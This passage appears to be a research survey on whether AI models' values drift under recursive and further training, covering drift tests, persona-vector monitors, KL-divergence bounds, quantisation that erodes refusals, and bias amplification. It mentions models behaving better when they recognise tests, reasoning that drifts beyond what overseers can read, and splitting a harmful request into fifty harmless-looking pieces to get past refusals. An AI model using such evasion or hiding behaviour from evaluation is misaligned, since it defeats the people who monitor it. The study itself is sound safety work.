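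A test can also miss rare failures by chance. If a model refuses all 876 requests, its true rate of compliance could still be as high as one in 300, at 95% confidence. A test that includes only harmful requests cannot show whether a model has begun refusing harmless ones. Larsen found the lowest compliance at the highest temperature and suspects that garbled replies were the cause, so a badly collapsed model might look unusually safe.

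Questionnaires and forced choices ask a model directly what it approves of or prefers, but the form of the question can affect the answer. A one-word answer to a yes-or-no question combines the model's moral verdict with any preference for the word "yes" or "no" and for the option listed first or last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by varying each independently, using twenty moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials on ten leading models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91 on a scale that runs to 1, almost all of which came from a preference for the word "no" and the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased on the standard check but strongly preferred to give the affirmative verdict, whatever the wording.

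A shift in any of these habits between generations would look like a change of moral view. Asking each question in several forms largely solves this. When Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 logically equivalent versions, their positions differed between versions by only 0.10 to 0.21. A deeper problem remains because models' actions can differ from what they state. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial gaps between the two.

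Model-graded trait scores come closer to measuring conduct. A judge model reads an ordinary reply and grades it against a rubric, for instance from 1 to 7 for how far it respects human oversight. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies rubrics and test items for this, and suggests using system prompts to push a model up and down each scale as a check. Judges make mistakes, but these largely cancel in the comparison if the same judge makes the same mistakes on both generations. They do not cancel if the judge changes in between, which is a real risk when the judge is a commercial model that its provider updates without changing the name. The scores also miss any change that the judge is unable to detect.

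Internal readings bypass the replies. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these activations that tracks a trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to display the trait, for example flattery, and then to suppress it. A judge model keeps only the coherent replies that do as instructed. The vector is the difference between the average activations at a chosen layer:

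$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

To monitor a later model, researchers measure how far its average activations have moved along *v*. The original work found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the evidence that these vectors causally affect behaviour: adding one to a model's activations induces the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

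In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues extracted seven such directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, from four open models. They tracked each model along these directions while fine-tuning it on harmful and harmless data. On data it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of the misaligned versions and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. They consider loss and perplexity "largely blind" to this kind of change. But harmless fine-tuning also moved the readings substantially, and the monitor may need recalibrating for other training set-ups. The method requires access to a model's internals and covers only the traits researchers choose to extract.

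### A calibrated test for disposition drift

Suppose a fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rise is evidence that the model has changed only if it is larger than the variation between repeated tests of an unchanged model, which few studies report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) treats the test like a laboratory scale that needs checking before use.

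Each question about a disposition has six paraphrases. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. Thirty more test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests come from an existing benchmark. A separate model sorts each reply into categories, one of which counts as aligned. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points. Because the six paraphrases are not independent evidence, the unit of statistical analysis is the question, not the reply.

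Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from each model, which should differ only by chance. On self-interest, they typically differed by about 3 points, with no consistent direction. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2% to 16% from the grader, so adding questions improves precision far more than using a better grader would.

The smallest drift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, that is about 3 points for a model that nearly always gives the aligned answer and 6.5 to 11 points for more variable models. On the 35 harmful requests, it is 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these limits takes four times as many questions. When the test finds no drift, the result includes how large a drift could still be present.

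To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the fraction of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

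| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Training on medical advice had changed how the models answered questions about their own power, as drift in character should. With reasoning on, however, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful, although its internal readings had already shifted at lower percentages. In a follow-up run on the model trained on 75% harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the visible drift from 21 points to 5. A developer who tests a successor only in its default setting, with reasoning on, could therefore approve a model that behaves quite differently when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

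In a preliminary run, a score averaged over seven dispositions did not move beyond the noise, because the change was concentrated in two of them. An average can therefore hide a change in values, just as average perplexity can hide a loss of rare text. The questions also look like test questions, so they could miss drift in a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Kaplan found that the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no less than the others, which is somewhat reassuring about accidental drift but not about deliberate concealment. The experiments covered two small models and one round of fine-tuning, so they show what the instrument can detect but not how much drift a chain of generations would produce.

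### Why the first model is the reference

Suppose the rate of aligned answers falls by one percentage point each generation, and a test detects a 3-point change 80% of the time. If the test compares each model with its predecessor, it detects the drop about 15% of the time, not far above its false-alarm rate of 5%. A developer could approve ten generations in a row while the rate fell by ten points. If the test compares each model with the first one instead, it has an 80% chance of detecting the drift after three generations and about a 96% chance after four. Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the initial model so that noisy changes between cycles do not mask the long-term trend.

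Small changes inside a model can also add up to a large one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 saved versions of OLMo 3 during pretraining. Vectors from neighbouring versions pointed in similar directions throughout, but the earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This complicates internal monitoring, because the direction used to measure a trait shifts along with the trait. The early vectors still steered the finished model, though, so a direction taken from the first model probably remains usable for some time. Nghiem and colleagues take this approach, keeping the first model's direction fixed.

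Comparison with the previous model is still useful for finding which generation caused a jump. A comparison can also isolate one cause. Kaplan, for example, used a model fine-tuned on correct advice as the reference, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning. For a chain of generations, that reference would hide part of the problem, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and weaker refusals are equally risky for users whatever the cause.

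If the first model is the reference, developers must keep it running and test it alongside each successor, because Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers. They must also keep the same prompts and judge. Any faults in the first model become part of the reference, so if it flattered users, later models that haven't drifted from it will flatter them too.

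## What stable text statistics guarantee about behaviour

Testing every successor against the first model takes a lot of work. Developers could skip these tests if stable text statistics guaranteed stable values, as the second premise implies. That guarantee does hold in one idealised case.

### Models with identical outputs

If two models give the same probability to every reply to every prompt and use the same sampling settings, they show every behaviour at the same rate. They therefore share every disposition, including those nobody has thought to test.

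The match even extends to part of the models' internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that turn a prompt into a list of numbers, its representation, and compare it with a stored list for each possible next token. If two such models give identical probabilities in every context, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, much like two copies of a map, one of which someone has rotated and stretched. (The theorem assumes that the representations span the whole space available to them.)

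A real successor's outputs are at best nearly identical to its predecessor's, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near-identity does not give the same guarantee as identity. They copy a model, shuffle which token each stored vector stands for, and adjust the copy's representations to match. They then scale up the stored vectors in both models until both are almost certain of the same next token in every context. The two models' outputs become arbitrarily close on average, but no linear transformation relates their representations. The remaining differences are in the tiny probabilities of unlikely tokens, which hardly affect the average. This matters for developers who monitor traits through a model's internals, and a similar problem arises for behaviour itself.

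### How much one behaviour can change

The standard measure of the difference between two models' outputs is the KL divergence. For one prompt, let *P*(*y*) be the old model's probability of reply *y* and *Q*(*y*) the new model's. Then

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{y} Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

The divergence is the average strength of evidence per reply, in nats, that the new model rather than the old one wrote it. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

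Now sort the replies into those that show some behaviour, such as helping with a burglary, and those that do not. Sorting discards information, so it cannot make the two models easier to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) uses in a quite different field, the theory of choosing among gambles with unknown payoffs. If the behaviour has probability *p* under the old model and *q* under the new one, then

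$$D(Q\,\|\,P) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A small divergence therefore limits how much a behaviour's frequency can change, but the limit is loose for rare behaviours. Suppose the old model shows a behaviour in one reply out of 10,000, and the new model's replies diverge from the old model's by 1 nat on average. The new model could then show the behaviour in as many as 15.5% of its replies. In a 500-token reply, that divergence averages 0.002 nats per token, so the old model's perplexity on the new model's replies would be only 0.2% higher than the new model's own.

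| Divergence per 500-token reply | Difference in perplexity | Highest possible rate, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.02% | 2.3% |
| 1 nat | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| 3 nats | 0.6% | 40% |
| 9.2 nats | 1.9% | 100% |

A model can reach these rates. Suppose a very large sample of the old model's replies is sorted into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. A new model that draws 15.5% of its replies from the first group and the rest from the second diverges from the old one by exactly 1 nat. The old model could have written every one of these replies, so a reader checking for odd prose would find none.

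The divergence can also be concentrated in a small part of the reply. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens, so the whole nat could fall there, with none in the other 490 or so tokens.

Real models differ by much more than 1 nat per reply. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergence between many pairs of models on 10,000 texts, in bits per byte. At about four bytes per token, 1 nat over a 500-token reply is roughly 0.0007 bits per byte. Two training runs of a 410-million-weight model that differed only in random seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, about 140 times as much. The median divergence between a model and its fine-tuned version was 0.40 bits per byte. Even versions of one model saved 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining, differed by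 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte.

Most of the divergence could come from harmless differences in wording, so these figures do not imply that the models had different values. But they do mean that if a developer sets a limit on divergence loose enough for two runs of the same training recipe to meet, it will hardly constrain rare behaviours.

### Rare situations disappear in the average

The divergence discussed so far is for a single prompt. Perplexity and similar statistics average over a large body of text, so each kind of situation counts only in proportion to how often it occurs.

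Suppose that harmful requests make up one in 100,000 of a model's contexts, and that its successor refuses 1% of them where the old model refused 99%. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) gives the formula for a symmetric reversal of this kind, with *a* = 0.01 here:

$$(1-2a)\ln\frac{1-a}{a} = 0.98 \times \ln 99 \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

A divergence of 4.5 nats is large on a harmful request. Averaged over all contexts, it is 4.5 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.00005 nats per reply, which is less than a ten-millionth of a nat per token in a 500-token reply. A perplexity of 20 would change in the sixth decimal place, although the model had lost almost all of its refusals.

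Such a loss would matter a great deal in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. At one billion queries a day, the model in the example would receive 10,000 harmful requests. The old model would help with 100 of them and the new one with 9,900. A random sample of 1,000 queries would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one harmful request.

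Developers can get round this by testing harmful requests directly. Jones and colleagues tested requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, measuring the probability that each query would elicit harmful information, even when a typical reply was safe. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so developers can use small tests to forecast the risk in large-scale use. Forecasts from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries in 86% of cases. However, the method needs queries aimed at the behaviour in question, which a sample of ordinary text does not supply.

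### Compressed models that stop refusing

Developers often compress a finished model through quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer digits. This is a good test of the second premise, even though it is not recursive training, because engineers commonly check that it has left perplexity or output quality unchanged.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed only the cache in which a model stores intermediate results about earlier tokens. Compressing Mistral-7B's cache to four bits per number raised perplexity by just 3%, but the model then answered 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused. A 3% rise is about 0.03 nats per token, or 15 nats per 500 tokens. If the replies themselves changed that much, the change would be more than large enough for a one-in-10,000 behaviour to become certain. Xu and colleagues attribute the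 lost refusals to the fact that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations. They estimate that rounding errors damage these directions 100 to 1,000 times more than the activations as a whole, and perplexity roughly reflects the damage to the whole.

In a wider comparison, measures of output quality were also unreliable guides to safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format across six models. In nine of them, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, replies scored 8.5 points higher for similarity to reference texts while the refusal rate fell by 68 points. Every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure was positively correlated in some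 models and negatively correlated in others. Kadadekar had a second AI judge re-grade 11,470 replies, and none of the nine cases changed.

Both studies show that a model's text statistics can stay steady while it stops refusing some requests it used to refuse. They don't establish how often this happens in a chain of models trained on one another's text, since rounding errors and synthetic data may damage a model in different ways.

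### What perplexity on human text measures

The KL divergence *D*(*Q*‖*P*) averages over what the new model writes, while *D*(*P*‖*Q*) averages over what the old model writes. The two can differ greatly. In the example where a behaviour rises from one in 10,000 to 15.5%, *D*(*Q*‖*P*) is 1 nat and *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is 0.17 nats.

Collapse studies usually measure perplexity on human text, which averages over what people write. With *H* for human text and *M* for the model, and everything in nats per token,

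$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = \text{entropy of } H + D(H\,\|\,M)$$

The entropy is the unpredictability of human text and is the same for every model, so a change in perplexity reflects a change in *D*(*H*‖*M*). This divergence becomes large when a model gives very low probability to something people write, so it is a sensible measure of how much rare content the model has lost.

*D*(*H*‖*M*), which averages over human text, is a poor measure of new behaviour. Suppose a model begins to write, in one document out of a hundred, something that no person would ever write. It has to take that 1% of probability from everything else, which raises *D*(*H*‖*M*) by only 0.01 nats per document. The reverse divergence, *D*(*M*‖*H*), which averages over the model's text, would be infinite.

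Perplexity also measures how far each model is from human text, so two models can have the same perplexity and still differ from each other. Suppose people divide evenly on a political question, and a model takes one side in 70% of its texts while its successor takes the other side in 70%. Both models are equally far from human text, so their perplexities are identical even though the successor has reversed its predecessor's view. A developer could therefore hold perplexity on human text constant through every generation and still miss the change.

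By these standards, the stability found in collapse experiments is also very approximate. In the OPT-125m experiment, the smallest lasting rise in perplexity that Schaeffer and colleagues saw was 12.5%, or about 59 nats per 500 tokens.

Comparing models with each other directly is better, but small steps add up faster than each step's divergence suggests. If a behaviour starts at a rate of one in 10,000 and each generation may diverge from its predecessor by 1 nat, the rate can reach 15.5% in the first generation and 79% in the second. The second generation's divergence from the original model would then be at least 6.8 nats, although the divergences of the two steps add up to only 2.

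### Keeping a model close to an imitation of people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning. Developers often add a KL penalty during this training to keep the model from moving too far from a base model that has learned to predict human text. They hope a model that stays close to an imitation of people will not do things people would never do.

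A model trained to imitate people has seen only some of their behaviour, so in an unfamiliar situation it must assign some probability to conduct they would always avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealised predictor assigns a good deal of probability to *simple* conduct, because simple patterns are the hardest to rule out. Reinforcement learning can then turn this unlikely conduct into a habit while increasing KL divergence only slightly. Collecting more human data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because new kinds of situation keep arising.

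One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. In a simulated conversation, Mixtral played a student and a second model, trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and its total divergence from Mixtral over the 256-token conversation was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student stayed silent too, which the scoring program counted as neutral and gave half marks. The teacher used most of its 20 nats early on to establish the silence, and continuing it added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model's teaching better 89% of the time.

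A model allowed 10 nats of divergence from the imitation can make a pattern about 22,000 times more likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who apologises for being a nuisance. So a model could stay within 10 nats of the imitation and still be more than 10 nats from real people. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence, because a limit per token allows more total divergence as conversations get longer.

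Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns a predictor that no one can build, and their experiment used a crude reward and one base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a more mixed conclusion about KL penalties, proving that they can work well when very large errors in the reward are sufficiently rare but can fail completely otherwise. The reward models examined in that paper seemed to be of the safer kind. Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence a better constraint than total variation distance, the obvious alternative, because anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible. They object instead to the choice of reference. The same objection applies to using human text as the reference in recursive training, since a model can predict human text very well and still assign some probability to conduct that later training might amplify.

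### When a limit on divergence does protect a value

A small limit on divergence protects a behaviour if it holds in every context where the behaviour matters. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and its successor's replies diverge from its own by at most 0.01 nats on each harmful request, the successor complies with at most 2.7%. The developer can know this without judging any of the successor's replies.

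The same limit is weaker for rarer behaviours. A behaviour that starts at one in 10,000 could become 38 times as common. A stricter limit applies to every possible reply, not just to the average. If the new model makes no reply to a prompt more than, say, 1% likelier than the old model did, no behaviour can become more than 1% more common on that prompt. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses both kinds of limit to cap the chance that a model reproduces a protected work, compared with a model that never trained on it. The version based on average KL needs an extra condition, that the ratio between the two models' probabilities is rarely far from its typical value.

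A limit that holds for every prompt can still fail over many prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright condition and still enable users to copy a work word for word, because the condition gives no guarantee against a series of prompts. Refusals have the same weakness, because divergences add up over a conversation. Fifty replies at 0.1 nats each total 5 nats, more than the 4.5 needed to reverse the refusals in the earlier example. Someone could exploit this by breaking a harmful request into fifty harmless-looking pieces.

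Developers can impose such a limit during training by penalising divergence from a reference model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) examines this as a defence against the kind of general misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues' insecure-code training produced. The penalty suppresses the effect, but a small amount of training without it brings the problem back. The penalty also makes it significantly harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that differ from what it already does. A successor is supposed to improve on its predecessor, so developers cannot keep it close in every context. They have to decide where it must stay close, which requires knowing which values they want to keep.

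### When the text changes and the values may not have

The second premise can also fail in the opposite direction, because text statistics can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to values. Users complain about the odd prose of some recent models, and programs now translate it into plain English. In one example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge," which states the same rule.

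Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give that example and study where such language comes from. They define language drift as the KL divergence of a model from human language, *D*(*H*‖*M*), averaged over prompts, which is the same direction that perplexity on human text measures. They consider reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, and earns a reward only if the answer is correct. The reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, so the reasoning can move away from human language without limit while the reward keeps rising. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to keep predicting a fixed set of examples, including their reasoning, and they prove that this puts a finite limit on the drift.

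These theorems concern what training permits, not what usually happens. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but that result depends partly on how they define drift. Under their definition, a model that is certain of the right answer has infinite drift, even if its prose is ordinary, because it gives no probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write.

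Three small base models were each trained on school mathematics problems in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Other models then tried to guess each final answer from part of the written reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. It was also harder to follow for copies of the same model trained by reinforcement learning with a different random seed, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. Qwen showed almost no such drift. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering.

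Sullivan and Koller found that a reward for correct answers alone can move a model's language far from human language, so such a departure is not in itself evidence that values have changed. They did not test refusals, opinions or any other value. The compression experiments come closer to showing that values can survive a change in text statistics, since Xu and colleagues measured both perplexity and refusals. Llama-3.1's perplexity rose to 31 when it was compressed to three bits per number, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

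Larsen's suspicion that garbled replies can pass for safe ones applies here too. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) removed a large share of the weights from Llama-2 models. One method cut toxicity scores almost to zero because the output was no longer language.

Language drift makes it harder to check a model's values. Developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, partly to find out what the model is trying to do. If each training run produces its own way of writing, an earlier model may be unable to follow a later one's reasoning, even if both would refuse the same requests.

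## Bias and range of opinion under recursive training

If the findings on model collapse carry over to any values, they should carry over to those that can be measured as proportions of texts, because such proportions are themselves text statistics. An example is the share of a model's essays that take each side of a disputed question.

### How a minority view disappears

Suppose 1% of the texts on some question defend an unpopular view. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 independent texts, which are the only texts on the question that its successor trains on. Each text has a 99% chance of leaving the view out, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the view is missing from the successor's training data and from that of any later model trained only on the successor's output.

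The view's share can also grow by chance. If two of the hundred texts defend it, its share doubles, and the successor passes it on at 2%. The share keeps changing at random until the view either disappears or, in one chain out of a hundred, displaces all the others. About 53% of chains have lost the view after two generations and about 84% after ten. As with the bell curves earlier, the average share over all chains stays at its starting value, here 1%. Biologists call this process neutral drift when it affects a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers.

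The risk of losing an opinion through sampling noise depends on how many texts discuss the question, not on the size of the whole training set. In a sample of 10,000 texts on a question, the chance of missing a view found in 1% of such texts is practically zero. A web-sized training set has far more than 10,000 texts on abortion, but it may have only a hundred on a parish boundary dispute. Sampling noise therefore mostly threatens rare views on rarely discussed questions.

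### What a steady human share restores

Now let people write a fraction *h* of each generation's texts (the human share, written α earlier), and let *r* be the rate at which people defend the view. If the model defends it exactly as often as its training data did, and nobody selects among the outputs, the view's share *x* becomes, on average,

$$x' = hr + (1-h)x$$

Subtracting *r* from both sides gives *x*′ − *r* = (1 − *h*)(*x* − *r*), so the distance from the human rate shrinks by a fraction *h* in every generation. The distance halves in about seven generations with a human share of 10%, and in 69 with a share of 1%. Any human share above zero eventually brings the average back to *r*, whether it started above or below.

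A view that has vanished can also return. If ten of the 100 texts are human, the view has about a 10% chance of reappearing in each generation. With only 100 texts, its share is still typically off by about two percentage points, which is more than the view's entire share. With 10,000 texts per generation, it is typically off by only 0.2 points.

An anchor therefore protects the proportions of different opinions against sampling noise, just as it protects a vocabulary. But the formula assumes that models copy proportions accurately, which they often don't.

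### Copying the proportions or picking the likeliest answer

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a proportion can drift when models copy it imperfectly. In their example, some users of a photo-tagging program post its tags online, and developers later train a new version on them. The photos could include female health workers who might be either doctors or nurses, with twice as many labeled nurses in the training set. If the program tags all of them "nurse", it is right two-thirds of the time, and no other rule does better. If it tags a random two-thirds of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor", it is right only five times in nine, but it preserves the proportions.

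Suppose the training set starts with 3,000 such photos, 2,000 labelled "nurse" and 1,000 labelled "doctor". Each round adds 800 photos tagged by the program and 200 tagged by people, who still label two-thirds of them "nurse". If the program tags at random in the same proportions as its training set, the share labelled "nurse" stays at about 67%. If it always picks the likelier label, it never tags anyone a doctor, and about 933 of the 1,000 photos added each round are labelled "nurse". The share then reaches 87% after ten rounds and approaches 93% with further rounds.

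Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's outputs show a bias within some small error δ of the bias in its training data, whatever that data's proportions are. "Bias" here can be any measurable average, such as the share of nurses. If each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the model, and the error doesn't grow as the data do, they prove that the model's bias never moves further from the human level than

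$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The neutral formula gives the same limit. If every model overshoots the proportion in its data by δ, the drift stops once the model's output is δ/*h* away from the human rate, where *h* is the human share of the data and 1/*h* is (*m* + *k*)/*m*. An error of one percentage point can therefore grow to ten if the human share is 10%, and to two if it is a half. The tagger that always outputs "nurse" has an error of about 33 points on the original photos. Five times that is about 167 points, which is more than the largest possible error of 100, so the theorem gives no useful limit in this case.

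Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. In the first, half the pictures showed dogs, and an accurate image classifier supplied either 80% or half of the new labels. After 90 rounds, its share of dog labels had risen by only 0.8 points in the 80% case and 0.3 points in the other. The second task was describing people in photographs. For activities in which 70% of the people were women, the first model described people as women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with half, so the extra human labels made little difference. For activities with a male majority, the share of people described as women fell below 10%. These shifts are in opposite directions, so the total number of people described as women could stay level while the descriptions for each activity became more skewed.

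In the third task, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences, many of them offensive. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, the average number of quotation marks per text, a simple sign of repetitive output, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, the text equivalent of always picking the likelier label, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theorem's bound as estimated from the first model. Toxicity held steady at 14.5% under nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% under beam search. The human text was 23% toxic, so the beam-search models had moved further from it, though a developer might welcome the lower toxicity.

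One remedy for beam search was to train the model five times as long, which made it overfit its data and behave more like a sampler. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but perplexity on test data rose from 32 to 599. A developer who judged by perplexity would have rejected the model with the more stable bias.

Many common settings lie between proportional sampling and always picking the most likely answer. A sampling temperature of 0.9, for example, raises every probability to the power 1/0.9 and rescales the results, which slightly favours whatever is already likely. If a single word decides which side a text takes, a 20% minority falls to 17.6% after one generation and 8.7% after five. If human text makes up 10% of each generation's training data, the decline stops at about 6%, and if it makes up half, the decline stops at between 17% and 18%. Human text therefore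 still limits the decline, but it no longer returns the minority share to the human rate. Selecting which outputs to keep has a broadly similar effect, which a later section covers.

### Political leaning in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured a bias closer to what people usually mean by values. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then deterministically continued the articles block by block, as in the OPT-125m experiment. They trained the next model on that output, and so on for ten generations. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the outputs left, centre or right.

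GPT-2 leaned right before any fine-tuning, with 46.8% of its articles classed as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and recursive training raised it to a peak of 67.6% in generation 6. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so the left-leaning articles must have nearly disappeared. In one case the original article used the term "undocumented immigrants", and every generation's version used "illegal immigrants".

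The generated text was largely incoherent by generation 10, even though its perplexity fell throughout, normally a sign of improving quality. Repetitive text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The political result is weaker for the later generations because a classifier trained on real journalism was applied to incoherent text. The rise up to generation 6 is more credible, though the text had already begun to repeat itself in generation 0.

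Keeping 10% of the real articles in every generation lowered the right-leaning share to 41.9% by generation 10, and accumulating all the data lowered it to 42.7%. Both shares are well below where the chain began and not far above the 33% in the human articles. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded in the first version of the work that both methods curb the bias as well as the collapse. In the version published in December 2025, they conclude instead that bias amplification persists even when developers have controlled the collapse.

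That conclusion relies heavily on a second experiment, which started with only centrist articles. Keeping 10% of them prevented collapse, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, and Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of the anchor. However, all the retained articles were centrist, so *r* was 100%, and the neutral formula predicts a share of about 90% after ten generations without any amplification. The match is this close partly by luck, since the first model wrote only 72.9% centrist articles after training on nothing else. Still, an anchor should move a model's output towards the human articles, so the experiment is better evidence that human text pulls a model towards whatever opinions the text contains.

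Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to separate bias from collapse. A model that already leans one way may fit new data most easily by strengthening the weights responsible for the lean. They illustrate this with a simulation that "pretrains" a curve on lopsided data, then repeatedly refits it to data that began balanced. Each refit gives extra weight to the regions where the previous curve gave high probability. The curve drifts back towards its original lopsidedness and narrows, even with 100,000 samples per generation. Without the extra weighting, it stays where it is. The simulation assumes that training favours a model's existing preferences, so it shows only what happens if that is true.

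Their evidence from inside the model is weaker than it appears. Across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, the weights of 3,243 of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias and those of 1,033 with changes in quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. They take this small overlap as a sign of distinct mechanisms, but two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance. The overlap suggests that bias and quality vary more or less independently, which is enough to make quality a poor guide to bias but doesn't show that each has its own mechanism.

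The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper reports growing bias even with nucleus sampling, under which Taori and Hashimoto found stability. The results are compatible because the training setups differed. Taori and Hashimoto restarted from the same pretrained weights in each round and kept adding human text, while Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model further on its own output, with no human text in the main arm. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) extends the question to more traits and to models with up to 70 billion weights.

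### Gender and occupation in biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, from August 2026, uses a newer model and makes the stronger claim that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. If so, a developer who watched only those signs would miss the early increase in bias.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 short human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then ran five rounds of training on synthetic biographies. In "seeded" generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of each human biography and continued it. In "few-shot" generation, it read three human biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. Each new batch replaced the previous one. They ran both methods under continual training, which they call recursive contamination, and under restart training.

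To measure bias, they gave the model unseen human biographies and two professions to choose from, such as attorney and paralegal, or nurse and physician. For each profession they took the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. They combined the 28 differences into one gap, in percentage points, by taking their root mean square, which gives large differences more weight. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

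| Training after the first human round | Perplexity on the round's own training data | MMLU score (%) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, seeded | 16.1 → 10.6 | 42.1 → 32.1 | 13.2 → 19.4 |
| Continual, few-shot | 16.1 → 11.3 | 42.1 → 24.6 | 13.2 → 13.5 (peak 18.8) |
| Restart, seeded | 16.1 → 15.6 | 42.1 → 39.1 | 13.2 → 17.9 |
| Restart, few-shot | 16.1 → 14.3 | 42.1 → 37.3 | 13.2 → 18.9 |
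| Control: the human biographies again, continual | 16.1 → 12.0 | 42.1 → 34.6 | 13.2 → 12.6 |

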